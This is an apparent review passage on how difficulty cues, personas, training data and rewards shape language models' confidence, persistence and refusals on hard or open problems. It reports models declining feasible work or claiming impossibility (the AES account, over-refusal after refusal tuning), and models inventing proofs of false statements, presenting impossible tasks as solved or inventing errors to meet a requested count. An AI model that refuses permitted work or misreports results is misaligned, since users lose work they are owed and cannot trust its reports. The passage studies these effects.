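An "open" label on a problem is good evidence that a model will fail to solve it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean solve rate of 14.0% for the same model on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. It is therefore reasonable for a model to estimate a 5% chance of solving such a problem.

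However, a low chance of success is a poor reason not to try. A 3% success rate on 68 problems yields about two solutions. At a budget of $300 per problem, the total is $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. Anyone who values a solution at more than that should want the model to attempt all 68. The answering threshold applies to giving an answer that might be wrong. An attempt that ends with "I could not solve this" uses only computing time, so a model needs far less confidence to begin an attempt than to announce a proof.

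The label can also exaggerate the difficulty. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Some problems then stay open partly because few people are working on them. The failed attempts described in a model's training data were also made by humans and weaker models, so they may overstate how hard the problem is for the current model. For a famous conjecture, the label in the prompt adds no information, since the model can already identify the problem's status from its name.

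Models can be much too confident about open problems when asked to pick ones they could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. It was better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 26 problems it rated at 70% or higher included six of the nine it solved.

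The request probably caused some of this overconfidence. If a model can identify only ten conjectures it could probably settle, it can't list 100 without exaggerating, much as the models in Yang's experiment invented errors to reach a suggested total. The model also chose the problems itself, so it was more likely to pick ones whose difficulty it had underestimated. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally rate open problems as beyond their ability. Depending on what the prompt asks for, they may refuse to start on one conjecture and state a 60% chance of settling another.

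### OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt

The best-known attempt to remove the "open" cue is the prompt with which GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges that visits no point twice. The conjecture states that a graph has a collection of cycles that uses every edge exactly twice, as long as no edge is the only connection between two parts of the graph. For a triangle, the collection is the triangle counted twice.

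OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains several instructions aimed at giving up. The table paraphrases them.

| Instruction | What it removes or replaces |
|---|---|
| Assume that a complete affirmative proof exists | Replaces "nobody has solved this" with "this has a solution", and also gives the direction of the answer |
| Do not search the web merely to learn whether the conjecture is open, and do not answer that it is open | Keeps out new reminders of its status and removes the easiest way to decline |
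| Do not return partial results, a "best effort" summary or an explanation of why the problem is difficult | Removes replies that look helpful but amount to declining |
| Do not return merely because current approaches fail | Stops the model from treating its own failures as proof that the task is hopeless |
| Spend at least eight hours before thinking of returning or giving up | Replaces the model's judgement about when to stop with a fixed minimum |

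The prompt still indicates that the problem is open. It names the conjecture, and the instruction not to answer that the conjecture is open is a fairly strong clue that it is. The instruction changes how the model may use that information.

Much of the rest is practical help. OpenAI let the model run up to 64 agents at once and told it to keep most of them unaware of the favoured approach so that they would explore different ideas. It also assigned some agents to look for errors in every candidate proof, with a list of likely mistakes such as treating a closed path that repeats an edge as a cycle. The first instruction in the table is partly a hint too, since a model told that the conjecture is true need not look for counterexamples.

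Sutherland described most of the prompt as "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort", which is a fair description of its purpose. The published evidence can't show that telling the model not to give up was all the proof took, although Scientific American presents it that way. The evidence consists of one success, and OpenAI has published no run with the same model, agents and critics but without the lines about giving up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, pointing out that companies report only their successes.

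The Decoder also reports that the model finished in just under an hour, although the instruction, read literally, set a minimum of eight hours. The instruction may still have kept the agents going when their first ideas failed.

Persistence could plausibly help with this problem in particular. Bloom called the proof "short, elementary" and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. In Bloom's account, a human who expected to fail might have tried the natural version of the key step, seen it fail and stopped, whereas the AI kept trying small variations. Bloom also expects that only a small share of open problems are like this, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

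### Encouragement during long runs

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published the same month, gives a fuller account of a model giving up. A researcher wanted Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best known attacks on AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. Cryptographers study weakened versions of AES with fewer than the usual ten rounds of scrambling. At first Claude would not try, claiming that no improvement was possible. One early run ended with the explanation that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most studied cipher of its type.

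The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, don't try, and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions so that they would look for new ideas, and found some that helped against the six-round version. When the researcher asked for seven rounds, Claude went back to simple attacks and later proposed switching to another cipher. In three more messages, the researcher told it to stay on the target and look for something worth publishing. Three days later, Claude had the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The whole effort used about a billion output tokens and cost roughly $100,000.

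*Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, observes that the researcher offered nothing more helpful than "keep trying". But the messages also ruled out easy results and a change of target, which changed what counted as finishing the task. Claude's early report may well have been correct, since there was probably nothing *easy* to find. Each message also led to many more hours of computing. To isolate the effect of encouragement, Anthropic would have to compare these messages with a plain "continue", using the same number of tokens for both.

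Anthropic's other result that month suggests that running several agents independently protects against one of them giving up, whatever its reason, without the need to encourage them. Two Claude agents were studying the same idea for attacking HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. One rejected the idea too early as infeasible, and the other made it work.

Encouragement has also failed. The researchers on the AdaBoost problem told their models that they had made good progress and must keep pushing for a complete solution. The models made no real progress after that, and the researchers changed how they worked. Successes with encouragement are more likely to be published than failures, so this negative report deserves some weight.

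### Testing the label itself

Only one study, a small pilot, seems to have varied the "open" label on the same problems. In *When Math Models Think a Problem Is Unsolved*, Sai (2026) gave 20 solvable problems to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a close relative of the small model that Lugoloobi and Russell steered towards "easy". Each problem appeared in four versions: with no frame, as known to be solved, as a contest problem, and as possibly open or unsolved. Compared with no frame, the "open" frame lowered accuracy from 60% to 45%, raised abstention by five percentage points (one problem), and slightly increased the language of self-doubt in the model's answers.

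Sai then repeated the neutral and "open" versions with an instruction to put the final answer before the explanation. Accuracy was 55% in both. Sai concludes that much of the original gap came from the format of the replies. An automatic grader may miss a correct answer if an "open" frame leads the model to discuss the problem's status or to end with a remark about uncertainty. The automatic grader that Cacioli tested often missed correct answers.

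Another possible explanation is that putting the answer first hid an effect of the "open" frame. A model that states its answer first can't use the written explanation to work it out, so if the frame made the reasoning shorter or worse, that would not have affected the answer. A better control would let the model reason as usual and then ask for the final answer alone in a second message.

The samples are also too small to be conclusive. The original gap was 12 right answers against nine. Even if only those three answers changed, chance alone would move all three in the same direction a quarter of the time. The gap's disappearance is just as uncertain. If an "open" frame turned 25% of answers from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, an experiment would need about 120 problems to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

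In a larger study, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave OpenAI models up to three passes at each. In the first pass, the model could search the web and made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture. Some replies seemed to be more about the literature than about solving the problem. For the later passes, Jenne and colleagues removed web search and told the models not to discuss the conjecture's status, not to infer that it was unsolvable and not to stop because it was "labeled open". The study did not isolate the effect of these instructions.

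The first pass produced proposed solutions to 82 of the 200 conjectures, the second to 26 of the remaining 118, and the third to 17 of the last 92. The later passes added proposed solutions to 43 problems abandoned in the first, but not all of this gain can be attributed to their instructions. Those passes also used stronger models and included the earlier attempts, and a second try would solve some problems under any instructions.

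A proper test could use research questions that have been solved but whose solutions are still unpublished. The experimenter would label each question as open, label it as recently solved, or leave it unlabeled. Every run would have the same budget, and a computer would check the proofs. Recording serious attempts separately from successes would show whether the label affects effort, ability or both.

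### The cost of the opposite cue

Telling a model that a statement is true can mislead it more than telling it that nobody has proved the statement. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) altered 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of a plausible but false statement. GPT-5 accepted the false statement and offered a "proof" in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%.

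The rates were usually higher on problems that the model couldn't solve in their original, true form. The table covers the 318 problems that originally asked for a proof.

| Share of false statements "proved" | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 83.3% |

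Telling a model that a proof exists does the most harm when the model is least able to check that claim. This is a problem for anyone who wants to encourage a model working on open problems, where checking is hardest.

Believing the user isn't unreasonable in itself, because the statement after "Prove that" in an exercise is nearly always true. By the odds standard, the phrase should raise the model's confidence that the statement is true, but it can't justify inventing a step that doesn't follow. Petrov and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried 97.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model follows the user's direction rather than its own view. The result shows that the direction matters, but not that the model knew which version was true. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026)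 has more direct evidence, reporting that models can notice that a task is impossible and still present it as solved.

Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check a statement before proving it cut the rate at which it accepted false statements by 34.4 percentage points. Because the rate covers only false statements, it doesn't measure whether the instruction also makes the model reject true ones. For Qwen3-4B, repeated rounds of checking with a warning about false statements lowered the rate from 55.5% to 32.1%. Choosing replies by stated confidence helped much less. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 replies per problem from two models and kept the one with the highest or lowest confidence, which lowered the rate by at most 6.4 points.

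OpenAI's prompt gave some protection against false proofs by requiring critics to attack every candidate, but the critics could not have helped if the conjecture itself had been false. A false conjecture can look convincing. Woodruff and colleagues describe the 2015 conjecture that Gemini disproved as natural, and a proof of it would have improved the known guarantee for a simple method of assigning items. If the July prompt had used that conjecture instead of the one about cycle double covers, it would have told 64 agents to look for a proof that doesn't exist and forbidden them to return without it.

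Of the 125 solutions proposed in the study by Jenne and colleagues, 70 were counterexamples and 55 were proofs, so a model told to assume that each conjecture was true would have missed more than half of them. Counterexamples may be rarer for older or more carefully stated conjectures. Some of those in the study exploited a condition that whoever posed the conjecture had probably just forgotten to write down, and conjectures from recent papers have survived less scrutiny than those from the 1970s.

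According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, Google's researchers advise asking for either a proof or a disproof. Jenne and colleagues did so in every pass. In the first, they also told the model that "unresolved" was an acceptable verdict and that a flawed proof was far worse than an honest failure. A user can combine these instructions with the order not to stop because a problem is open, and so ask for a serious attempt without predicting its outcome.

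## Roles and self-descriptions that imply ability

How hard a problem is depends on who attempts it. Telling a model "You are a first-year student" can therefore suggest that it will fail a physics problem, just as "This is very hard" does, and "You are a professor of physics" can suggest that it will succeed. Both role descriptions are difficulty cues because they suggest how likely success is without supplying any physics.

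Users often assign such roles in the hope of better answers, and developers give their assistants whole characters. Telling a model that it is a layman doesn't remove anything it has learned. Lower confidence is correct if the model imitates a layman's mistakes, because its accuracy falls, but it is an error if the model answers as well as before.

### Experts and laymen

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024. The models answered multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level, in groups of ten. They also predicted in a separate prompt how many of the ten they could get right, a method called answer-free confidence estimation. The researchers then repeated this with three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person.

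They compared each role with the model's predictions about itself:

overplacement = (C_role − A_role) − (C_self − A_self)

C is the predicted share of right answers and A is the actual share. On expert-level physics, for example, GPT-4o with no role predicted 57.8% and scored 41.1%. If it predicted 80% in an expert role and still scored 41.1%, overplacement would be 22.2 points. When accuracy stays the same, the two A terms cancel and overplacement is the difference between the two predictions.

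All three models overestimated their accuracy in the expert role and underestimated it in the layman role. Llama and GPT-4o also underestimated it in the role of a randomly chosen person, while Claude's predictions for that role were fairly balanced. Actual accuracy was about the same in every role. Xu and colleagues report the sizes of these shifts only in charts, and conclude that stated confidence depends more on the role than on actual performance.

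The prompts Xu and colleagues used can't show whether the role of expert or layman makes a model doubt its own answers. To get answers, they told the model "You are a" layman or expert. To ask about confidence, they described a third person, A, and asked how many questions A could answer correctly. An expert would get more right than a layman, so the models' predictions were sensible. They look wrong only when compared with the model's own scores, which don't measure how A would do. The experiment does show that a model told to answer as a layman still answers as it normally would.

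### Demographic roles

The demographic experiment is a better test, because both prompts addressed the model as "you". Both gave it a race, a gender and an age group, then one asked for answers and the other asked it to predict how many it would get right. In every role, Llama and Claude predicted fewer right answers than they got. Both were more underconfident as women than as men, and in the youngest and oldest age groups (18–24 and 55 or over) than in the ones between. GPT-4o's gap between confidence and accuracy hardly varied. The results on race are unclear, because Xu and colleagues describe the Asian role as more confident than the others in one place and list it among the underconfident roles in another.

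Accuracy again changed little, so the roles didn't justify the lower predictions from Llama and Claude. Part of the drop could still be reasonable if the models took "you" to mean the character and predicted what an ordinary person would score on college chemistry. That reading wouldn't justify predicting lower scores for women than for men on the same questions. Asking how many of the model's own submitted answers will match the answer key would remove the ambiguity.

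A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026), presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%.

### Whether accuracy really stays the same

Accuracy may have stayed stable in these experiments partly because the models had to reply with option letters and no explanation, which left little room to reason in character or to refuse. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), an earlier study of social roles, models declined some questions because of the group they had been assigned, and the roles also led to more reasoning errors when the models did answer.

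*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of nine open models on 27 sets of questions. Expert roles had a positive or statistically insignificant effect on 78–100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But when Gemma-2-27b played a narrow specialist, its accuracy fell on 22% of the sets and rose on half as many. Raising the stated level of education had inconsistent or negligible effects, so a role with only primary schooling is not a reliable sign that a model will do worse.

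Details unrelated to ability sometimes lowered accuracy more. Giving a model a name or a favourite colour lowered it by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The measure used the worst result in each group of names or colours, so a typical name would lower accuracy less. Still, tests of a "layman" role need an irrelevant role as a control.

Nobody seems to have repeated the confidence experiments on models from 2026. The closest recent work measures the quality of longer answers. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and ran each task on eight models with and without the role. The role lowered every model's compliance with explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required format, by 17 to 30 percentage points. When a language model graded the answers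 against checklists, the role raised GPT-5.4's score for expert depth by 7.7 points. It did not raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for expert depth, and it lowered that model's score for correctness by 4.6 points.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and reports small overall differences. The roles made answers seem more expert and more structured, but less direct and harder to read. A user could easily mistake the professional tone for a sign that an answer is more likely to be right.

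### Training on first-person reactions

A role assigned in a prompt lasts for one conversation, but training can make a self-description persist, even if the training data never mention the tasks it later affects. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) based their hypothesis in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* on Aaron Beck's theory of depression, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and decides whether to try. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about what a model experiences.

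The researchers chose three pairs of beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. GPT-4o wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of each belief. There were about 343 replies per belief, all to the same events and questions, and words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of them. For each of ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they then trained a separate *adapter*, a small set of added weights, on each set of replies.

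To test whether the belief had spread beyond such reactions, Wu and colleagues used a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The main analysis used 60 situations on topics absent from the training, such as coping, memory and the causes of events. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Before training, the model chose the reply for each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training raised the trained belief's share by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

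Training on any first-person chat might have had a similar effect, so Wu and colleagues also trained adapters for three models on neutral replies to the same events. These adapters raised "worthy" by 13.9 to 24.4 points. But models with an adapter trained on a given belief chose that belief more often than models with the neutral adapter in every comparison, across six beliefs and three training runs per model. The size of the shift also depended on how the reactions were presented. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

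### "I don't know" after a right answer

The behavioural tests used five sets of adapters, three from training runs of Llama-3.1-8B and one each from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In one test, the models were given 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The first two columns of the table give the average probability of choosing "I don't know" on questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version answered correctly without that option. The last two give accuracy on all the questions without it.

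| | "I don't know", incapable | "I don't know", capable | Ratio | Accuracy, incapable | Accuracy, capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 | 53.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 | 62.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 | 63.4% | 65.2% |

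The "capable" and "incapable" versions had about the same knowledge, but the "incapable" versions were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to respond that they didn't know. These ratios make the effect look larger than it was because the "capable" versions almost never gave that response. Even the model most likely to respond this way put about 80% of its probability on answering.

Caution also rose about as much on questions the model got right as on questions overall, whereas useful caution would have risen mainly on the questions it got wrong. In Qwen3-8B, "I don't know" rose by 16.7 points on the questions both versions got right and by 15.8 points over all questions. In the other four sets, the two figures were also within a point of each other.

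As Wu and colleagues had predicted, the competence beliefs had the largest effect on this test in all five sets. Other signs of uncertainty were less specific. The next table shows the difference between the negative and positive belief in each pair, as a range over the five sets.

| | Worthless − worthy | Unlovable − lovable | Incapable − capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" (points) | +0.8 to +7.4 | −0.6 to +6.2 | +6.8 to +15.8 |
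| Stopping after being told an answer was wrong (points) | +1.9 to +12.5 | +0.1 to +9.8 | +9.2 to +13.9 |
| Giving up on hard problems (points) | +10.2 to +14.4 | −1.6 to +10.7 | +9.4 to +20.9 |
| Stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 9 | −2.45 to −1.39 | −1.36 to −0.85 | −2.33 to −0.73 |
| Accuracy on other factual questions (points) | −5.5 to −1.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | −4.0 to −0.5 |

To test stopping, Wu and colleagues told the model that its answer to a mathematics problem was wrong, then compared the probabilities of replies that stop and replies that try again. "Worthless" training raised stopping almost as much as "incapable" training did, except in Qwen3-8B. Stated confidence and stopping also responded to negative beliefs in general, so neither is good evidence of a specific belief about ability.

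Similar drops in stated confidence also came with different increases in abstention. In the three Llama runs, "worthless" and "incapable" training lowered stated confidence by nearly the same amount, between 2.27 and 2.45 points. But "incapable" training raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 6.8 to 8.7 percentage points, while "worthless" training raised it by only 2.5 to 3.2. If models abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold, as Kumaran and colleagues propose, the "incapable" versions may also have had a higher threshold. Alternatively, stated confidence may mostly have reflected the gloomy tone of the training replies.

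Another possible explanation for the extra abstention is that the adapters made the words "I don't know" more probable everywhere. Direct imitation is unlikely, since the phrase appears in only four of the 343 "incapable" replies and in five of the "worthless" ones, which had a smaller effect. But the questionnaire results give some reason to suspect that the adapters made certain replies more probable regardless of the question. When Wu and colleagues subtracted how probable each reply was after the neutral prompt "Say something", the average shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Repeating the abstention test with an arbitrary label in place of "I don't know", as Ling and colleagues did with "Unknown", would help separate the explanations.

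The behavioural comparisons also lack a neutral baseline. Each compares a negative belief with its positive counterpart, so part of the gap could come from "capable" training making the models less willing to admit ignorance. The neutral adapters could settle this, but Wu and colleagues used them only for the questionnaire and some safety checks.

### The same belief in a prompt

Wu and colleagues also put the beliefs into prompts, without training the models. They used a one-sentence statement, a longer description of the character, or that description with examples from the training data. At least one kind of prompt reproduced the behavioural effect in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Four of the 16 concern whether a model states its own needs, which has little to do with ability. The other 12 concern competence. The effect was reproduced in ten of them, and both failures were in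 Qwen3-8B.

The one-sentence version is closest to an ordinary difficulty cue. The table compares it with training, giving the percentage-point difference between "incapable" and "capable".

| | "I don't know": training | "I don't know": sentence | Stopping: training | Stopping: sentence | Giving up: training | Giving up: sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 12.8 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 33.5 |
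| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 10.5 | 21.2 |

A single sentence affected whether the models gave up much more than training did in all four models, but in three of them it had a smaller effect on whether they said "I don't know". The models may have been playing an incapable character, and giving up on a hard problem fits that role more obviously than declining a factual question. They could also have taken the sentence as information from someone who knows their record, in which case some loss of confidence would be reasonable.

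These results come from small open models and synthetic reactions, each set written from a single belief. Real training data for an assistant's character would mix many attitudes, and in Llama-3.1-8B, mixing in replies from other beliefs weakened the effect. Wu and colleagues measured how inclined the models were to abandon hard problems by scoring ready-made replies instead of letting the models write their own, so the models never worked on the problems. Whether a model that describes itself as capable would solve more of them remains untested.

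## Training sets selected by difficulty

Wu and colleagues made models more likely to give up by training them on the words of someone who feels incapable. A training set that never mentions ability can also act as a difficulty cue if its builders selected questions by how often a model answers them correctly. Psychologists have tested something similar on people.

Van Marcke et al. (2024), in *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, gave students three simple visual tasks, such as judging whether a screen showed more red dots or more blue ones. Each student practised one task on easy trials, one on average trials and one on hard trials, and learned after every trial whether the answer was right. The feedback was positive on about 95% of the easy trials, 79% of the average ones and 60% of the hard ones. Whatever the practice, the test that followed mixed the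 three levels equally and gave no feedback. During the test, students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("certainly wrong") to 6 ("certainly correct").

Confidence averaged 4.88 after easy practice, 4.86 after average practice and 4.64 after hard practice, while accuracy and speed stayed the same. Nearly all of the effect came from hard practice, and it lasted throughout the test. In another experiment, every student practised on a mixture of trials but received invented feedback. Confidence then averaged 4.79 among students told they had done better than other participants, 4.64 among those told they had done as well and 4.41 among those told they had done worse, again with no difference in accuracy.

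Van Marcke et al. explain both results with a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. In its simplest form, the model implies

odds of being right = e^(2vx/σ²)

where x is the evidence gathered for the chosen answer, σ is the noise, and v is how fast the person believes evidence builds up in this task. Hard practice lowers v. Halving it turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so confidence falls from 90% to 75% on exactly the same evidence. The students' reaction to hard practice was partly reasonable, because they had an honest record of frequent failure and no feedback to show that the mix of trials had changed.

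Training data selected by difficulty can affect a model in this way only if the training connects the model's success rate with what it later says or does. Some kinds of training make that connection much more strongly than others.

### Refusal tuning

The most direct way to link difficulty to uncertainty is to write the uncertainty into the training answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that asks a model every training question once and sorts the questions by whether the model answered correctly. Each training example then contains the question, the correct answer, a follow-up about whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" if the model got the question right or "I am unsure" if not. In a variant that later became the usual form, "I don't know" replaces the answer to every question the model got wrong.

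Zhang and colleagues compared the main version of their method with ordinary training on the same questions. They ranked the answers by confidence and scored how well this placed correct answers above wrong ones. Their method scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, but only three of the gains exceeded three percentage points, all three in the largest model. The score also rises with accuracy, so it doesn't separately measure how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

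These labels are unreliable when they are based on a single attempt. If a model solves a question 30% of the time, two separate rounds of labelling will disagree about it 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Chance then largely determines whether training teaches the model certainty or ignorance about that question.

Refusal tuning can also make a model decline questions it could have answered, which researchers call *over-refusal*. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) propose two causes, one of which is that similar questions receive opposite labels. They found that the model's internal representations of many questions labeled "I don't know" were very similar to those of questions that kept their answers. A model that can't tell the two apart may learn to decline both.

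The other proposed cause is that the model learns during training while the labels stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it on the multiple-choice exam questions of the MMLU benchmark. The model improved on 69% of the questions where it had given the right option less than a 50% probability, though any rise in that probability counted, even one too small to change the answer. Refusal tuning would have kept the label "I don't know" on all of these questions. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended questions, the model improved on only 12–23% of those it had answered poorly.

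Zhu and colleagues developed CRaFT to reduce both problems. It drops questions the model was already improving on, then keeps the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: declined | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
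| No tuning | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| No tuning, prompt offers "I don't know" | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary refusal tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but it declined more questions than ordinary refusal tuning and answered fewer correctly. The same happened in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. Zhu and colleagues count it as an improvement because their score penalizes wrong answers heavily. On MMLU, one wrong answer from this model offsets about two right ones.

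The signal detection measure d′, which here shows how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, was 0.64 when the prompt merely offered "I don't know", 1.32 after ordinary refusal tuning and 1.39 with CRaFT. These figures assume that the tuned models could answer the same MMLU questions as the untuned one, which is only roughly true. On that assumption, ordinary refusal tuning made the model much better at choosing which questions to decline, while CRaFT mostly raised its threshold for declining.

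The mix of training examples may also cause over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every question with its answer, although Llama-3-8B could answer two-thirds of the test questions. They kept this ratio in all their versions of refusal tuning, so comparing the versions can't show how much the ratio contributed. After ordinary refusal tuning, the model declined only 14.5% of MMLU questions, so it didn't simply copy the ratio.

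### Why reinforcement learning drops the easiest and hardest questions

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts questions and receives a reward when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt with the rest:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

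Here rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation. Training makes an attempt more probable if its A is positive and less probable if its A is negative. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure is

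1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model attempts a question eight times, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% when it solves the question half the time, 57% when its success rate is 10% or 90%, and 8% when it is 1% or 99%. Developers therefore often save computing time by removing questions the model almost always or almost never solves.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, first remove problems that a weaker model solves too often, then keep those that the model they are training solves at a moderate rate. With limits of 10% and 80%, for example, a problem attempted 16 times would stay if the model solved it between two and 12 times. For part of their data, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, keep questions that the model answers correctly in between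 one and seven of eight attempts.

Such a filter keeps the model's success rate in training closer to 50% than it would be in ordinary use. Hard practice made the students less confident, but it need not do the same to the model, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six succeed, each success gets +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The total is zero in both cases, so the model learns which attempts beat its own average but gets no direct information about how high that average is. The students, by contrast, saw "Wrong!" on four in ten hard practice trials.

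If this argument is right, difficulty filtering alone probably has little effect on stated confidence, but it could still have indirect effects. Training on hard problems may reward habits such as checking each step or trying another method, and a model might state lower confidence after a response in which it repeatedly reconsidered its work.

### A reward that favours guessing

The reward affects abstention more predictably than the filter does. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. The penalty λ for a wrong answer is then zero, and so is the answering threshold. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, because a guess might earn 1 and can't earn less than 0.

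In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this training affects a model's responses to unanswerable questions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unsolvable, for instance by removing a necessary fact. In one problem, a number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the task was to find it from the average of the rest. The altered version left out where the list began. After standard training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

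Shi and colleagues trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After standard training, the models still refused at most 16% of the questions in any of three unanswerable sets, and usually close to none. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and rewarded the models for refusing the replacements. Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training, then the result with the replacements.

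| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Refused, unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Right, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Right, AMC 2023 competition | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

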